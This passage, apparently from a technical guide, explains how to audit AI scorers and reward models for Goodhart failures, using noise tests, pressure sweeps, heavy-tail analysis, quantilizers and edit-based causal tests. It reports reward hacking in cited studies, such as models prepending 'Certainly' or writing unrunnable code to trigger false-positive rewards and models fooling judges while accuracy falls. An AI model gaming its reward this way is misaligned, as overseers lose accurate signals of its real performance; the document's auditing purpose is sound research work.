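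## Testing for noise in the score

Every scorer makes some random errors, so finding noise does not show that noise alone explains why selected outputs are worth less than their scores. For the simplest kind of noise, a short formula predicts the shortfall from noise alone, and an audit can check that prediction.

### How large the shortfall should be

Take the earlier model, U = V + X, with V and the noise X independent and normally distributed. Let b be the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in value:

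b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The quantity V − bU has zero covariance with U, because Cov(V, U) and b·Var(U) both equal Var(V). For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so knowing U does not change the expected value of V − bU. It follows that

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + b(u − E[V] − E[X]).

An output's expected value is therefore closer to the average than its score is, by the factor b. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this result and an approximate version for noise that stays within narrow bounds.

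Suppose V and X both have mean 0 and variance 1, so that b is one half, and the system keeps the highest-scoring of 100 outputs. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the chosen output's score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55, and its value averages half of that, about 1.77. The table shows how these averages change as the noise shrinks.

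| Noise variance | b | Winner's average score | Winner's average value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |

A better judge gives its winner a lower score, because less of that score is luck. A team that chose the judge whose winner scored higher would therefore choose the worse judge.

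The formula implies three signs of noise in the score. The winner's score is higher than its value on average, and the difference grows with n. The audited value also rises with n. If a second scorer with independent errors rescores the winners, its scores average 1.77, because its errors played no part in choosing them.

The second sign is the most informative. Gao and colleagues point out that if this kind of noise were the score's only fault, true quality would always rise with the score. In their experiments, true quality eventually fell, so either the noise had a different distribution or another Goodhart mechanism was at work.

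### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, used this overstatement to explain why oil companies earned poor returns on drilling rights bought at auction. Each company estimated the value of a tract, and the company that overestimated it most tended to win, which became known as the winner's curse. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the optimizer's curse, which occurs even without rival bidders. Anyone who picks the option with the highest of several noisy estimates, as in best-of-n, should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

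The highest score is still the best choice when b is positive and the same for every output, because a higher score then means a higher expected value. The ranking can change if some outputs have noisier scores than others. At the mathematics interface, suppose V still averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10, but the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 only on algebraic solutions and 5 on arithmetic ones. An algebraic solution that scores 85 has an expected V of 72.5, as before. For arithmetic solutions b is 0.8, so one that scores 80 has an expected V of 76 and is the better choice. Smith and Winkler's remedy also works in this case, because it shrinks each estimate by its own factor before choosing the highest result.

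The overstatement also matters when the system compares the winner with something outside the group. If the lesson writer should only get solutions worth at least 80, a winner that scores 85 seems to qualify but is on average worth well under 80. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the idea to language-model systems that repeatedly revise themselves. Suppose the mathematics system tries a new generator prompt every night and keeps it only if it beats the best score so far. A mediocre prompt that gets one lucky score can then block better prompts for weeks. Scoring the current prompt again alongside each new one solves this.

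### Running the test

Before any selection, the investigator has two scorers with independent errors score the same ordinary solutions. The covariance between the two sets of scores equals Var(V), because the errors contribute nothing to it. Dividing this covariance by the variance of the judge's scores gives b. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 throughout, the covariance is 100 and the variance is 200, so b is 0.5.

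The formula now predicts that the best of four solutions will score 74.6 on average and get a mark of 67.3 from the teacher. For the best of sixteen, it predicts the 85 and 72.5 given earlier. The teacher then marks a sample of winners at each n. A hundred winners are enough to estimate the average gap at n = 16 to within about 1.6 points, because the test measures an average rather than a rare event.

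If the marks rise roughly as predicted, the investigator does not need another explanation. If they level off or fall between n = 4 and n = 16 while the scores keep rising, normal noise cannot be the cause. If the marks rise but the gap is larger than predicted, the two scorers most likely share some errors. Shared errors add to the covariance, so the calculation counts them as value and b comes out too high.

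For the same reason, running one judge twice is a poor substitute for a second scorer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports more than 10,000 judgments by language models, with 50 trials per question. Noise within a single judge accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores. In a setting like that, b can be at most about 0.55, and it is lower if the judge makes the same mistakes every time. Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero made the judgments more consistent but not fully consistent. Greater consistency does not show that b is higher, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

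### What averaging removes

The most direct remedy is to score each output several times and average the scores. Averaging k independent scorings divides the noise variance by k, so the second and third rows of the table correspond to two and four scorings. With a fixed number of scorings, generating fewer outputs and scoring each more than once can produce a better winner. Given 100 scorings, the winner's true value averages 1.84 when 50 outputs are scored twice, compared with 1.77 when 100 are scored once and 1.76 when 25 are scored four times.

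*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates that a benchmark of 100 pairwise comparisons contains about 14 wrong outcomes if the judge compares each pair once, and about 5 if the majority of 11 trials decides each outcome. Repeating the comparison does not remove a bias that recurs in every trial. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, favoured whichever answer came first on 72% of questions. Using an even number of trials and swapping the order of the answers in half of them would largely cancel this bias.

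In general, if k errors have equal variance and each pair has correlation c, their average is only as good as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent errors. This number never exceeds 1/c. In the best-of-100 example, if the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited panel only halves the noise variance, and the winner's value cannot rise above 2.05.

Panels of language models reach this limit quickly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, mainly on tasks of judging whether one sentence follows from another. By the formula above, the nine were worth about two independent judges, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member on any dataset. Two effective votes out of nine imply a correlation of about 0.44, so adding more judges of the same kind would never raise the number of effective votes above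 2.3. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula gives the reduction in variance directly only if the judges' errors have equal variances.

A scorer that works differently is therefore usually more useful than another similar judge. At the mathematics interface, a program that recomputes every line of arithmetic would miss many things, but its errors would be largely unrelated to the judge's. The team can add the program's result to the score to improve the choice, or keep it out of the selection and use it to estimate the winners' value, but it cannot use the same result for both. Once the system selects on the program's output, it also selects for the program's errors, so an unbiased estimate requires fresh evidence.

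Shrinkage takes almost no work once the team knows b. If all the scores are equally noisy, it doesn't change which option is chosen and corrects only the option's expected value, which is enough for a threshold or budget decision.

### Random errors in training

In reinforcement learning the system does not keep a single winner, but noise has a similar effect. Consider a pass/fail verifier with a false-positive rate (the share of wrong responses it accepts) and a false-negative rate (the share of correct responses it rejects). If its errors are otherwise random, the average reward for a correct response exceeds that for a wrong one by

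J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

A positive J means that reward still favours correct responses, just as a positive b means that higher scores still indicate better outputs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, use J to connect several results, including those of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-3B to write code while randomly flipping some of the verdicts on its responses. The model learned when J was positive, learned nothing when J was zero and got worse when J was negative. At J = 0.3 it solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with a perfect verifier. The drop resembles the dilution that Arunkumar and colleagues saw with their noisy scorer.

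The most optimistic results come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection, each with three unit tests, and evaluated it on 90 others with the correct tests. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random, with probability p, whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of responses to it.

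With no noise, the average reward late in training was 0.890, up from 0.487 before training. It stayed within one percentage point of the no-noise result at every noise rate tested up to 20%, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment does not establish that 20% noise lowers the reward by at most one point.

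Much of this follows from how GRPO calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Reversing the rewards of a whole group only changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average update to the model is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so at 30% noise it is still in the right direction, at 40% of its full size. This ignores clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a response, and a small formatting penalty that Plesner and colleagues left uncorrupted.

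Errors on single responses harm training more than errors that reverse a whole group. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct. Comparing them gives no training signal, and reversing all eight verdicts doesn't change that. But if one verdict flips, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so training strongly discourages a correct answer. At 10% noise, final reward was 0.883 when Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups, 0.863 when they reversed all the test results for individual responses, and 0.852 when they reversed individual test results. The last two figures come from two runs each.

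Real verifiers probably fall between these patterns. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors within a group. By the formula for correlated errors, the eight errors in a group count as about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problems, which Xin did not separate out. Adding verifiers would not remove it, because it comes from the similarity of the answers in a group.

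### Errors that depend on the output

In all the flipping experiments, nothing the model does makes a favourable error more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared such random errors with systematic ones, which depend on the question and the response. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly, and added one kind of error at a time to the checker.

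Random checker errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. For example, when the checker rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. In one experiment, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that 85.6% of answers were correct after training with an accurate checker, compared with 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of reasoning that was mostly sound, and improvement stalled because every response earned full reward. With "python", the model wrote code that it could not run and followed it with an arbitrary number.

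Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the trigger appears before training and by its conditional advantage, meaning how much better or worse than average the responses containing it truly are. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear.

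The initial error rate was a poor guide to how well the models ended up performing. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. When it accepted them on only one side, it let through fewer wrong answers, but the models ended up worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

These results suggest a version of the noise test for use during training. If errors are random, the false-positive rate stays constant as the model changes. With the checker that accepted near misses on both sides, the rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 of 500 steps. An investigator can measure this rate by auditing a sample of responses, including rejected ones, at several points in training. A rising rate rules out purely random error. A constant rate does not prove that errors are random, because the model may not yet have found a trigger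 for false positives.

### Why studies disagree about noise

Plesner et al. and Egashira et al. mostly agree about random errors. Their conclusions differ because Plesner et al.'s main experiment redraws its errors each time, so the model has no persistent error to find, as they acknowledge. When Plesner et al. replaced the unit tests with a language-model judge that predicted the test results, the errors were no longer deliberately randomized. Final reward was 0.869 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. This decline looks more like Egashira et al.'s results than like the effect of random flipping, but each judge had only one run, and the experiment does not identify the cause.

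A systematic error is harmless, like ordinary noise, if training does not amplify it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, faulty unit tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps.

Gupta and Joshi describe work by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. These errors do not average out because they match what the model already tends to get wrong.

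Even when flips are random, results depend on the model and training method. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues found Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. J was still 0.4 in the Llama run, so the simple theory predicts slower learning and no collapse. El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a fixed training length, a KL penalty and no clipping, measured losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

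Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, which also complicates the evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct ones. Researchers still dispute the reason. One explanation is that the model had already seen the problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from partial text. A team that wants to know how much noise its own system tolerates should therefore include a run with random rewards. If that run also improves the model, good results with a noisy scorer are weak evidence of the scorer's quality.

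## Testing for outputs pushed beyond the scorer's range

If the audited value of the selected outputs rises and then falls as selection gets stricter, normally distributed noise cannot be the only cause. The outputs may have moved into a region where the score no longer tracks the goal. Researchers have measured this turning point for reward models since 2022, and an investigator can test for it at other interfaces.

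### The rise and fall of the true value

Gao and colleagues needed the true value of far more outputs than people could label, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as V. They also used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses by preference, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then used each smaller model's scores to optimize the outputs of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

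With both methods, V rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the original model, the gain in V closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α sets the early benefit of optimization, and β sets how quickly that benefit disappears. Both coefficients depend on the method and the scorer. For best-of-n, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope is infinite.

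The table shows the best-of-n formula evaluated at the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25. KL distance is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| n | KL distance | d | Gain in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

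The gain, d − 0.25d², peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. The peak is very flat. Best-of-16 already gets 90% of the maximum gain, so a team that doesn't know where the peak is loses little by stopping early. A decline is also hard to detect, because at n = 1,000, almost seven times the best n, the gain is only 5% below its maximum.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the score rose roughly in proportion to d. If noise were the only source of error, V would also rise in proportion to d, but its slope would be smaller by the shrinkage factor b. They therefore attribute the difference between the score's slope and α mainly to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, since it describes how V bends away from the straight line as outputs move further from the scorer's training data.

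β fell smoothly as the scorers got larger, which gives this reading some support, since β would be expected to fall if larger scorers are reliable over a wider range. But the coefficients only describe the shape of a curve, and noise with large, rare errors could also bend it. Gao and colleagues expect causal failures to look much like noise in their set-up. They did not expect any adversarial failures, because their models were too weak to carry them out.

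### What later experiments changed

Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the scorer led to better results, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If a scorer learns from M pairwise comparisons and the producer may move a KL distance of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

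√(min{log M, K}).

The proof uses a simplified model where the true values of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of these are relevant to a given prompt, the best of them is at most about σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above average, so no method using the data can gain more than that. A KL distance of K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K).

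Further optimization therefore gains nothing more from the data once K passes roughly log(pM). Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the useful KL distance. For best-of-n, the largest useful n thus grows no faster than M, and possibly only as fast as √M, since the upper and lower bounds in the proof differ by that much.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them, and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192. For the smallest scorer, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. These fits concern the height of the peak, so they are only indirect evidence about where it lies.

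V does not always rise before it falls. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, a model with 0.5 billion parameters initially solved 33% of test problems. After 150 steps of training against a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 9%, and the judge accepted nearly all its answers. When trained against a 7-billion-parameter judge, it still solved 33%. None of the twelve combinations of model and judge improved accuracy by more than four percentage points at any stage. The judges made errors on ordinary answers from the start, so training could exploit those errors without pushing outputs beyond their usual range. If V falls or stays flat from the first increase in pressure, an investigator should therefore suspect the scorer's errors on ordinary outputs before looking for extremal ones.

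A scorer's accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to where the turning point is. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that training with reward models of similar accuracy can produce models of quite different quality. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using other language models as judges. One judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of comparisons after 250 steps of its own training, and on 82.3% after 300 steps. The writer trained with the 250-step judge was nevertheless better, as measured by the same gold model.

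### Whether a stronger producer reaches the limit sooner

Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of producer, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one did not reach the edge of the scorer's range faster. It started from a higher V and gained less, but V peaked at nearly the same KL distance for both, and the gap between score and V was almost the same.

Raychev and colleagues found a clear difference between writer sizes when the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. Quality peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter writer and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one, while two smaller writers were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps. With judges that answered immediately, larger writers did better. The two studies may not conflict, because one measured the peak in KL distance and the other in training steps, and models of different sizes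 can move different distances in one step.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* found no consistent effect of producer size, though its producers had only 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. How far training eventually fooled a judge depended more on how well that judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start, with a correlation of −0.69. The scorer seems to matter more than the producer, but the old turning point may not apply after a team switches to a larger producer.

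### Running a pressure sweep

A pressure sweep measures V at several levels of optimization while everything else stays the same. The mathematics interface normally uses best-of-sixteen, and a sweep there could work as follows.

1. Choose levels that start with no selection and go well beyond the level in use, such as n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. These are fairly evenly spaced in d.
2. Draw 256 solutions to each of 100 word problems and have the judge score them all. For each problem, find the winner among the first solution, the first four, the first sixteen and so on. All the levels then share the same problems and draws.
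3. Pass every winner through the lesson writer. Shuffle the resulting pages and have the teacher mark them without seeing n or the score. If one solution wins at several levels, its page needs only one mark.
4. Compare the average marks with those that noise alone predicts. With the earlier figures, the shrinkage formula gives 60, 67.3, 72.5 and 76.6 for the first four levels. At n = 256 it no longer applies, because many winners would tie at the judge's maximum of 100.
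5. If the marks fall, repeat the best level and the worst level on fresh problems.

Suppose the marks are 60, 67, 71, 69 and 61. With 100 marks per level, the difference between two levels is accurate to about 2.2 points, so the drop from 71 to 69 could be chance, but the drop to 61 is real. The judge's scores would have kept rising. Going back to sixteen draws should restore the marks to about 71. If it doesn't, something else has changed, such as the lesson writer or the difficulty of the problems.

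This pattern alone doesn't establish extremal Goodhart. The investigator also needs to know whether the judge misjudges solutions in that region generally or only the ones that won. If the winners at n = 256 tend to have fourteen steps, the investigator can ask the generator for fourteen-step solutions directly and have the teacher mark a random sample of them. If the judge overrates these as much as it overrates the winners, the problem is how it scores long solutions. If it scores them accurately on average, length doesn't explain the overrating, and the winners either share some other feature or were scored too high by chance.

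Another sign is that the turning point moves when the scorer is trained on examples from the new region. The designers could retrain the judge on marked solutions of up to fourteen steps and repeat the sweep. If the judge's model of the relation was too simple, V should peak at a higher n. If the mathematics is beyond the judge's ability, more examples may not help, and the peak will stay about where it was until the designers use a stronger judge.

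For reinforcement learning, the investigator saves versions of the producer during training and audits a sample of outputs from each. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so versions saved at regular intervals are roughly evenly spaced in d, the square root of KL distance. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL distances are not comparable between the two methods. Plotting V against the score made the methods look more alike.

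One set of audits can also be used to estimate V at many levels. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes HedgeTune, which takes outputs with known scores and true values. It weights each output by n·u^(n−1), the density of best-of-n winners at rank u, and finds the n at which the weighted average of V stops rising. For large n, almost all the weight falls on the top few outputs, so the estimate is only as good as the audits of those outputs.

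Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as n grows, V under best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This holds if V rises with the score up to some rank and falls beyond it, but not for every bounded V, as they claim. Suppose V is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average V of the winners is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.99 at n = 5,000, so it turns twice. A sweep over n is therefore reliable only for the levels it covers.

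### Why the size of rare errors matters

The noise formula assumed normally distributed errors, which are light-tailed, meaning very large ones are extremely rare. Heavy-tailed errors are also usually small, but very large ones are much more common. This difference matters more under harder selection, because a very high score can come from a good output, a large error or both.

Suppose V is standard normal and an output scores 10. If the error is also standard normal, V and the error are about 70 billion times as likely to both be 5 as to be 0 and 10 respectively, so the top scores still go to good outputs. If instead the probability of a large error x falls only as 1/x³, a V of 0 with an error of 10 is about 30,000 times as likely as both being 5. The score is then almost certainly a mistake, and the output is probably no better than average.

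El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied how the correlation between measure and goal changes among the top-scoring outputs. The correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly when the errors are normal and independent of the goal. When the errors are exponentially distributed and the goal has a maximum, the goal eventually stops improving but does not decline. The correlation among the top scores can become negative when the errors follow a power law, like the 1/x³ above.

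One suggested rough limit for heavy-tailed errors is that selecting a fraction of outputs smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. The limit is about the top half of outputs at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Best-of-sixteen selects roughly the top 6%, which would require a correlation of about 0.998. Few judges come close to that, so this limit would rule out most uses of best-of-n if heavy-tailed errors were common.

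These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops this assumption and adds a milder category, benign Goodhart, in which the correlation among the top scores disappears but the goal still rises to its maximum. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, the result is benign regardless of how the two are related.

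In another example from the same work, V has an exponential distribution and large errors tend to occur where V is small. Selecting for high scores then drives V towards its minimum, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. Surprisingly, V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. An investigator should therefore check both how common large errors are and which outputs have them.

Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the scores of the original model's outputs are heavy-tailed, some producers have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL distance. Suppose one output in a million gets a mistaken score of 10,000. A producer that gives this output once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 without improving V. Its KL distance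 is only about 0.006 nats, so the penalty barely increases.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises V without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They examined the scores two open models gave to random text and the scores one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to ordinary chatbot outputs. The results were mostly consistent with light tails.

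Kwa and colleagues also used an automated search to find inputs that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that a chatbot producing it 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from its original behaviour, while its average score would hardly rise. However, they expect that real errors are not independent of V, and later scorers could have heavier tails.

A judge that scores from 0 to 100 cannot produce heavy-tailed scores in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the score prevents the catastrophic result. The limit helps in training because it keeps a few absurd scores from dominating an average. But it doesn't change which solution ranks first, so if the judge occasionally gives nonsense full marks, nonsense will still be selected once n is large enough.

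### Lowering the pressure

The simplest remedy is to stop near the peak. At the mathematics interface, this means keeping n at sixteen, and in training, using the version of the producer with the best audited results. Early stopping requires some audits to locate the peak, and it forgoes any further gains that a better scorer could have made possible.

A KL penalty may do little more than limit how far the producer moves. Gao and colleagues trained producers with penalties of different strengths and found that the penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, as early stopping would, but did not change V at any given distance. It did raise the score at a given distance, which widened the gap between score and V. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

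A penalty can also be too strong. Raychev and colleagues varied the equivalent of penalty strength in DPO (direct preference optimization), a method that trains directly on a judge's preferences between pairs of outputs. Over about 260 steps, the weakest penalty gave the best stories, with a peak rating of 1,122 on a chess-style scale, compared with less than 400 for the strongest. Those producers had probably not yet reached the region where the judge fails, so the penalty only slowed their improvement.

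Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction q of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This makes any output at most 1/q times as likely as it was before selection. Best-of-n makes an output at most n times as likely, but it comes close to that limit for the highest-scoring outputs, where extremal and heavy-tailed errors do the most damage.

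A quantilizer with q = 16% has about the same KL distance as best-of-sixteen. Suppose one ordinary solution in 10,000 contains a mistake that would seriously mislead the student. With best-of-sixteen, up to 16 in 10,000 selected solutions could contain it, compared with about 6 for the quantilizer. But when the judge is sound, the quantilizer's choices are worse on average. With the normal noise from the earlier example, they would get an average mark of about 70.8, compared with 72.5 for best-of-sixteen.

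Soft best-of-n is a more gradual version of the same idea. It draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λU). As λ grows, the choice goes from nearly random to nearly the same as ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with an artificial scorer that was exact except among the top 5% of outputs, where higher scores meant lower value. With a well-chosen λ, the average true value was about 10% higher than with ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Choosing λ also requires audited outputs.

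All these methods reduce pressure on every output, including good ones that the scorer rates correctly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts an estimate of the scorer's uncertainty from each score, which penalizes outputs unfamiliar to the scorer. On GSM8K word problems, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, but with the penalty it kept rising. The method depends on detecting unfamiliar outputs, so it would not help against a scorer that misrates familiar ones.

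### When several components leave the range together

In a system with several components, limiting the pressure on each one may not be enough, because pushes that are safe individually can add up. Manheim calls this accidental steering. In his overfishing example, each group sees only its local stock, and the whole population collapses once the total catch is too large. In another example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an unremarkable biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

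Suppose the mathematics system gains two sub-agents, an explainer that adds four steps to each solution and a checker that adds five. The generator still writes five steps. For a solution of k steps, the teacher's mark is still 50 + 6k − 0.4k² and the judge's score is 54 + 3.2k.

| Components in use | Steps | Judge's score | Teacher's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 5 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
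| Generator and explainer | 9 | 82.8 | 71.6 |
| Generator and checker | 10 | 86.0 | 70.0 |
| All three | 14 | 98.8 | 55.6 |

Neither new sub-agent lowers the teacher's mark when tested separately. Together, the two lower it by more than fourteen points, while the judge gives its highest score yet. Removing either one restores the mark, so each team could reasonably blame the other's component.

To find this kind of failure, the investigator has to vary the components together and audit the final output. Two sub-agents give four combinations, as in the table, but ten would give 1,024, so it is more practical to start with all of them switched on and remove them one at a time. It also helps to record properties of the finished output, such as its length, and compare them with the range on which the designers checked the judge. The judge's scores on solutions of nine and ten steps were already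 more than eleven points too high, which would have been a warning even though the marks had not yet fallen.

Manheim notes that quantilizers can prevent a single agent from over-optimizing by accident but are not effective against failures that arise from interactions between agents. A quantilizer inside the explainer would limit how unusual the explainer's additions were, but it would not account for the checker's additions. The system needs a limit on the combined output, such as a maximum of seven or eight steps for the whole solution, the length at which the teacher's marks peak.

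## Testing for features that raise only the score

A pressure sweep can show that V has stopped rising with the score, but not whether some feature of the outputs is raising the score without raising V. Garrabrant pointed out that causal Goodhart disappears when the system only samples high-scoring outputs. An investigator can therefore sample outputs that already have the feature, edit other outputs to add it, and check whether V rises in each case.

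### Sampling against editing

Suppose a system answers questions and its scorer tends to give long answers higher scores. The investigator first compares the generator's long answers with its short ones. Then the investigator lengthens the short answers without adding information and compares each one with its original. An auditor who doesn't know the scores judges V in both comparisons. Invented results might look like this.

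| Comparison | Change in U | Change in V |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally long answers against naturally short ones | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Lengthened answers against their originals | +0.5 | 0 |

U rises by the same amount both times, so the problem can't be detected from the scores alone. The audits show that long answers are better only because of something that usually comes with length, probably the amount of information. While the system only selects answers, scoring longer ones higher is useful because it favors the more informative answers. If a new prompt or a round of training makes the generator pad its answers, the score rises by 0.5 but the user gains nothing.

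If lengthening raised both U and V, length would help and the scorer would be right to reward it. If lengthening raised only V, the scorer would be failing to measure something valuable. If lengthening left U unchanged, the scorer would be responding to whatever accompanies length, and the producer would gain nothing by padding.

Comparing edited pairs also takes fewer audits than comparing separate groups. Suppose the teacher's marks at the mathematics interface have a standard deviation of 10 across solutions, but only 4 when the teacher marks the same solution repeatedly. With 100 solutions in each of two unrelated groups, the difference between the average marks has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With 100 edited pairs, it is about 0.6, provided the edit has the same effect on every solution. The teacher should see the two versions at different times and in random order.

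The edit has to match what an optimizer would do. "Add a closing check" could mean working through the solution again and fixing any mistakes, which would raise V, or just writing two lines in which the numbers agree. A generator under optimization pressure may learn the second version because it is easier, so the test should use that version.

### Why score curves hide the difference

Gao and colleagues describe causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart, and the invented example shows why they expected the two to look alike. When the system selects long answers, V rises by 0.4 as U rises by 0.5, a ratio of 0.8. Independent noise with a quarter of V's variance gives the same ratio, since b is then 1/1.25. A plot of V against U would have the same slope in both cases, so auditing more selected outputs would measure that slope more precisely but not distinguish the two.

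Editing an answer can distinguish noise in the scorer from a feature that raises only the score. If the scorer's errors are independent of what the answer contains, an edit changes the score U and the true value V by the same amount on average. A feature that reliably adds 0.5 to U and nothing to V is therefore a different kind of error.

Gao and colleagues use a similar example, in which informativeness makes answers both longer and better, and a reward model learns to score length. They write that selecting on this score gives longer answers that are no better. That seems too strong for best-of-n. As long as the generator's own long answers are more informative than its short ones, picking the long ones still helps. V stops rising when training teaches the generator to write longer answers that are no more informative, or when the remaining candidates are all equally informative. A team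 could get good results from best-of-n and poor ones from reinforcement learning with the same scorer.

### Edits that change too much

Few teams can edit hundreds of outputs by hand, so most will probably ask a language model to do it. But the model also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4o, which fixes typing errors in nearly everything it rewrites, whatever the instruction. Comparing originals with rewrites then also measures the effect of the typing errors.

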